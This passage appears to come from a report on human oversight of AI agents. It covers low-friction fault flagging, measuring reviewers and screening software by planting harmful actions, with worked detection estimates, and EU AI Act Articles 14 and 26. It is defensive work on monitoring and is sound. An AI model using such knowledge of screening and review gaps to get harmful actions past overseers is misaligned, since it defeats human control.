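Reviewers have less incentive to check for faults if each report makes extra work for them, so flagging a fault should take one click, with an optional explanation. Someone else can investigate and talk to the team that built the system. This spares the reviewer the sort of conversation that Bennett and Hatfield's junior auditors avoided. Those auditors were asking questions, and reporting a fault may be more awkward than that.

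Reviewers should hear what happened after each review, because people whose refusals change nothing have little reason to keep looking for problems. Organizations should also tolerate false alarms, because reviewers will learn to flag less if each one brings a complaint from a delayed colleague.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people who benefit from an approval should not be the ones to give it, and that output targets that discourage scrutiny be dropped. The first change is often impractical because a developer working alone with an agent is both its user and its overseer. A company could still send the few most dangerous actions to a colleague for approval.

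### Measuring detection with planted faults

The team can't tell from the approval rate whether any of these steps has worked, so it needs to plant harmful actions and count how many of them reviewers catch. It can do this safely by changing only the text that reviewers see, as in Anthropic's experiment. To test the screening software as well, the team has to show it the same false text.

Suppose the team plants five faults a day among the actions that the software screens. After 20 working days, it has planted 100 faults. The software has selected 75 of them for review, and reviewers have caught 38 of those. The estimate of s is 75 percent, plus or minus about 8 points, and the estimate of d is 51 percent, plus or minus about 11. The team can use these estimates to decide what to improve first. Raising s to 90 percent would increase the number of harmful actions caught each day from about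 1.5 to 1.8, whereas raising d to 80 percent would increase it to 2.4.

These figures are much less reliable for individual reviewers. With five reviewers, each would have seen about 15 planted faults in the month, and someone who catches half of all faults in the long run could easily score anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. A manager who ranked or disciplined people on one month's scores would mostly be responding to luck.

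Planted faults can make reviewers distrustful, for instance if their scores are used unfairly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Reviewers may also resent being tricked, or dismiss a real fault as another test. The team can reduce these problems by telling reviewers roughly how many faults it plants, revealing each one as soon as the reviewer has made a decision, and reporting only team results. But the individual bonuses in Yin and colleagues' scheme require individual results, so an employer may have to choose between a measure that staff trust and a stronger incentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

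Planted faults can test only for problems that someone thought of. Reid and colleagues propose a broader test, in which reviewers reconstruct what happened in a completed run, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The company then measures their accuracy, how long they took to understand the run, which handovers they missed, and how confident they were. This takes far longer than judging one action, so a team might do it monthly.

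### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this duty doesn't apply yet. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

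The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups.

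Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so it doesn't appear to rule out a short queue of selected actions. It also sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention tedium or distress. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could include breaks and a manageable workload, but the text doesn't define it. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one standard on high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

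Regulators will also find compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods, which may include checklists, can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff attended a course, but not that staff would notice when to press the button. Measuring how often staff catch planted faults would provide better evidence, but Article 14 doesn't require companies to do this.
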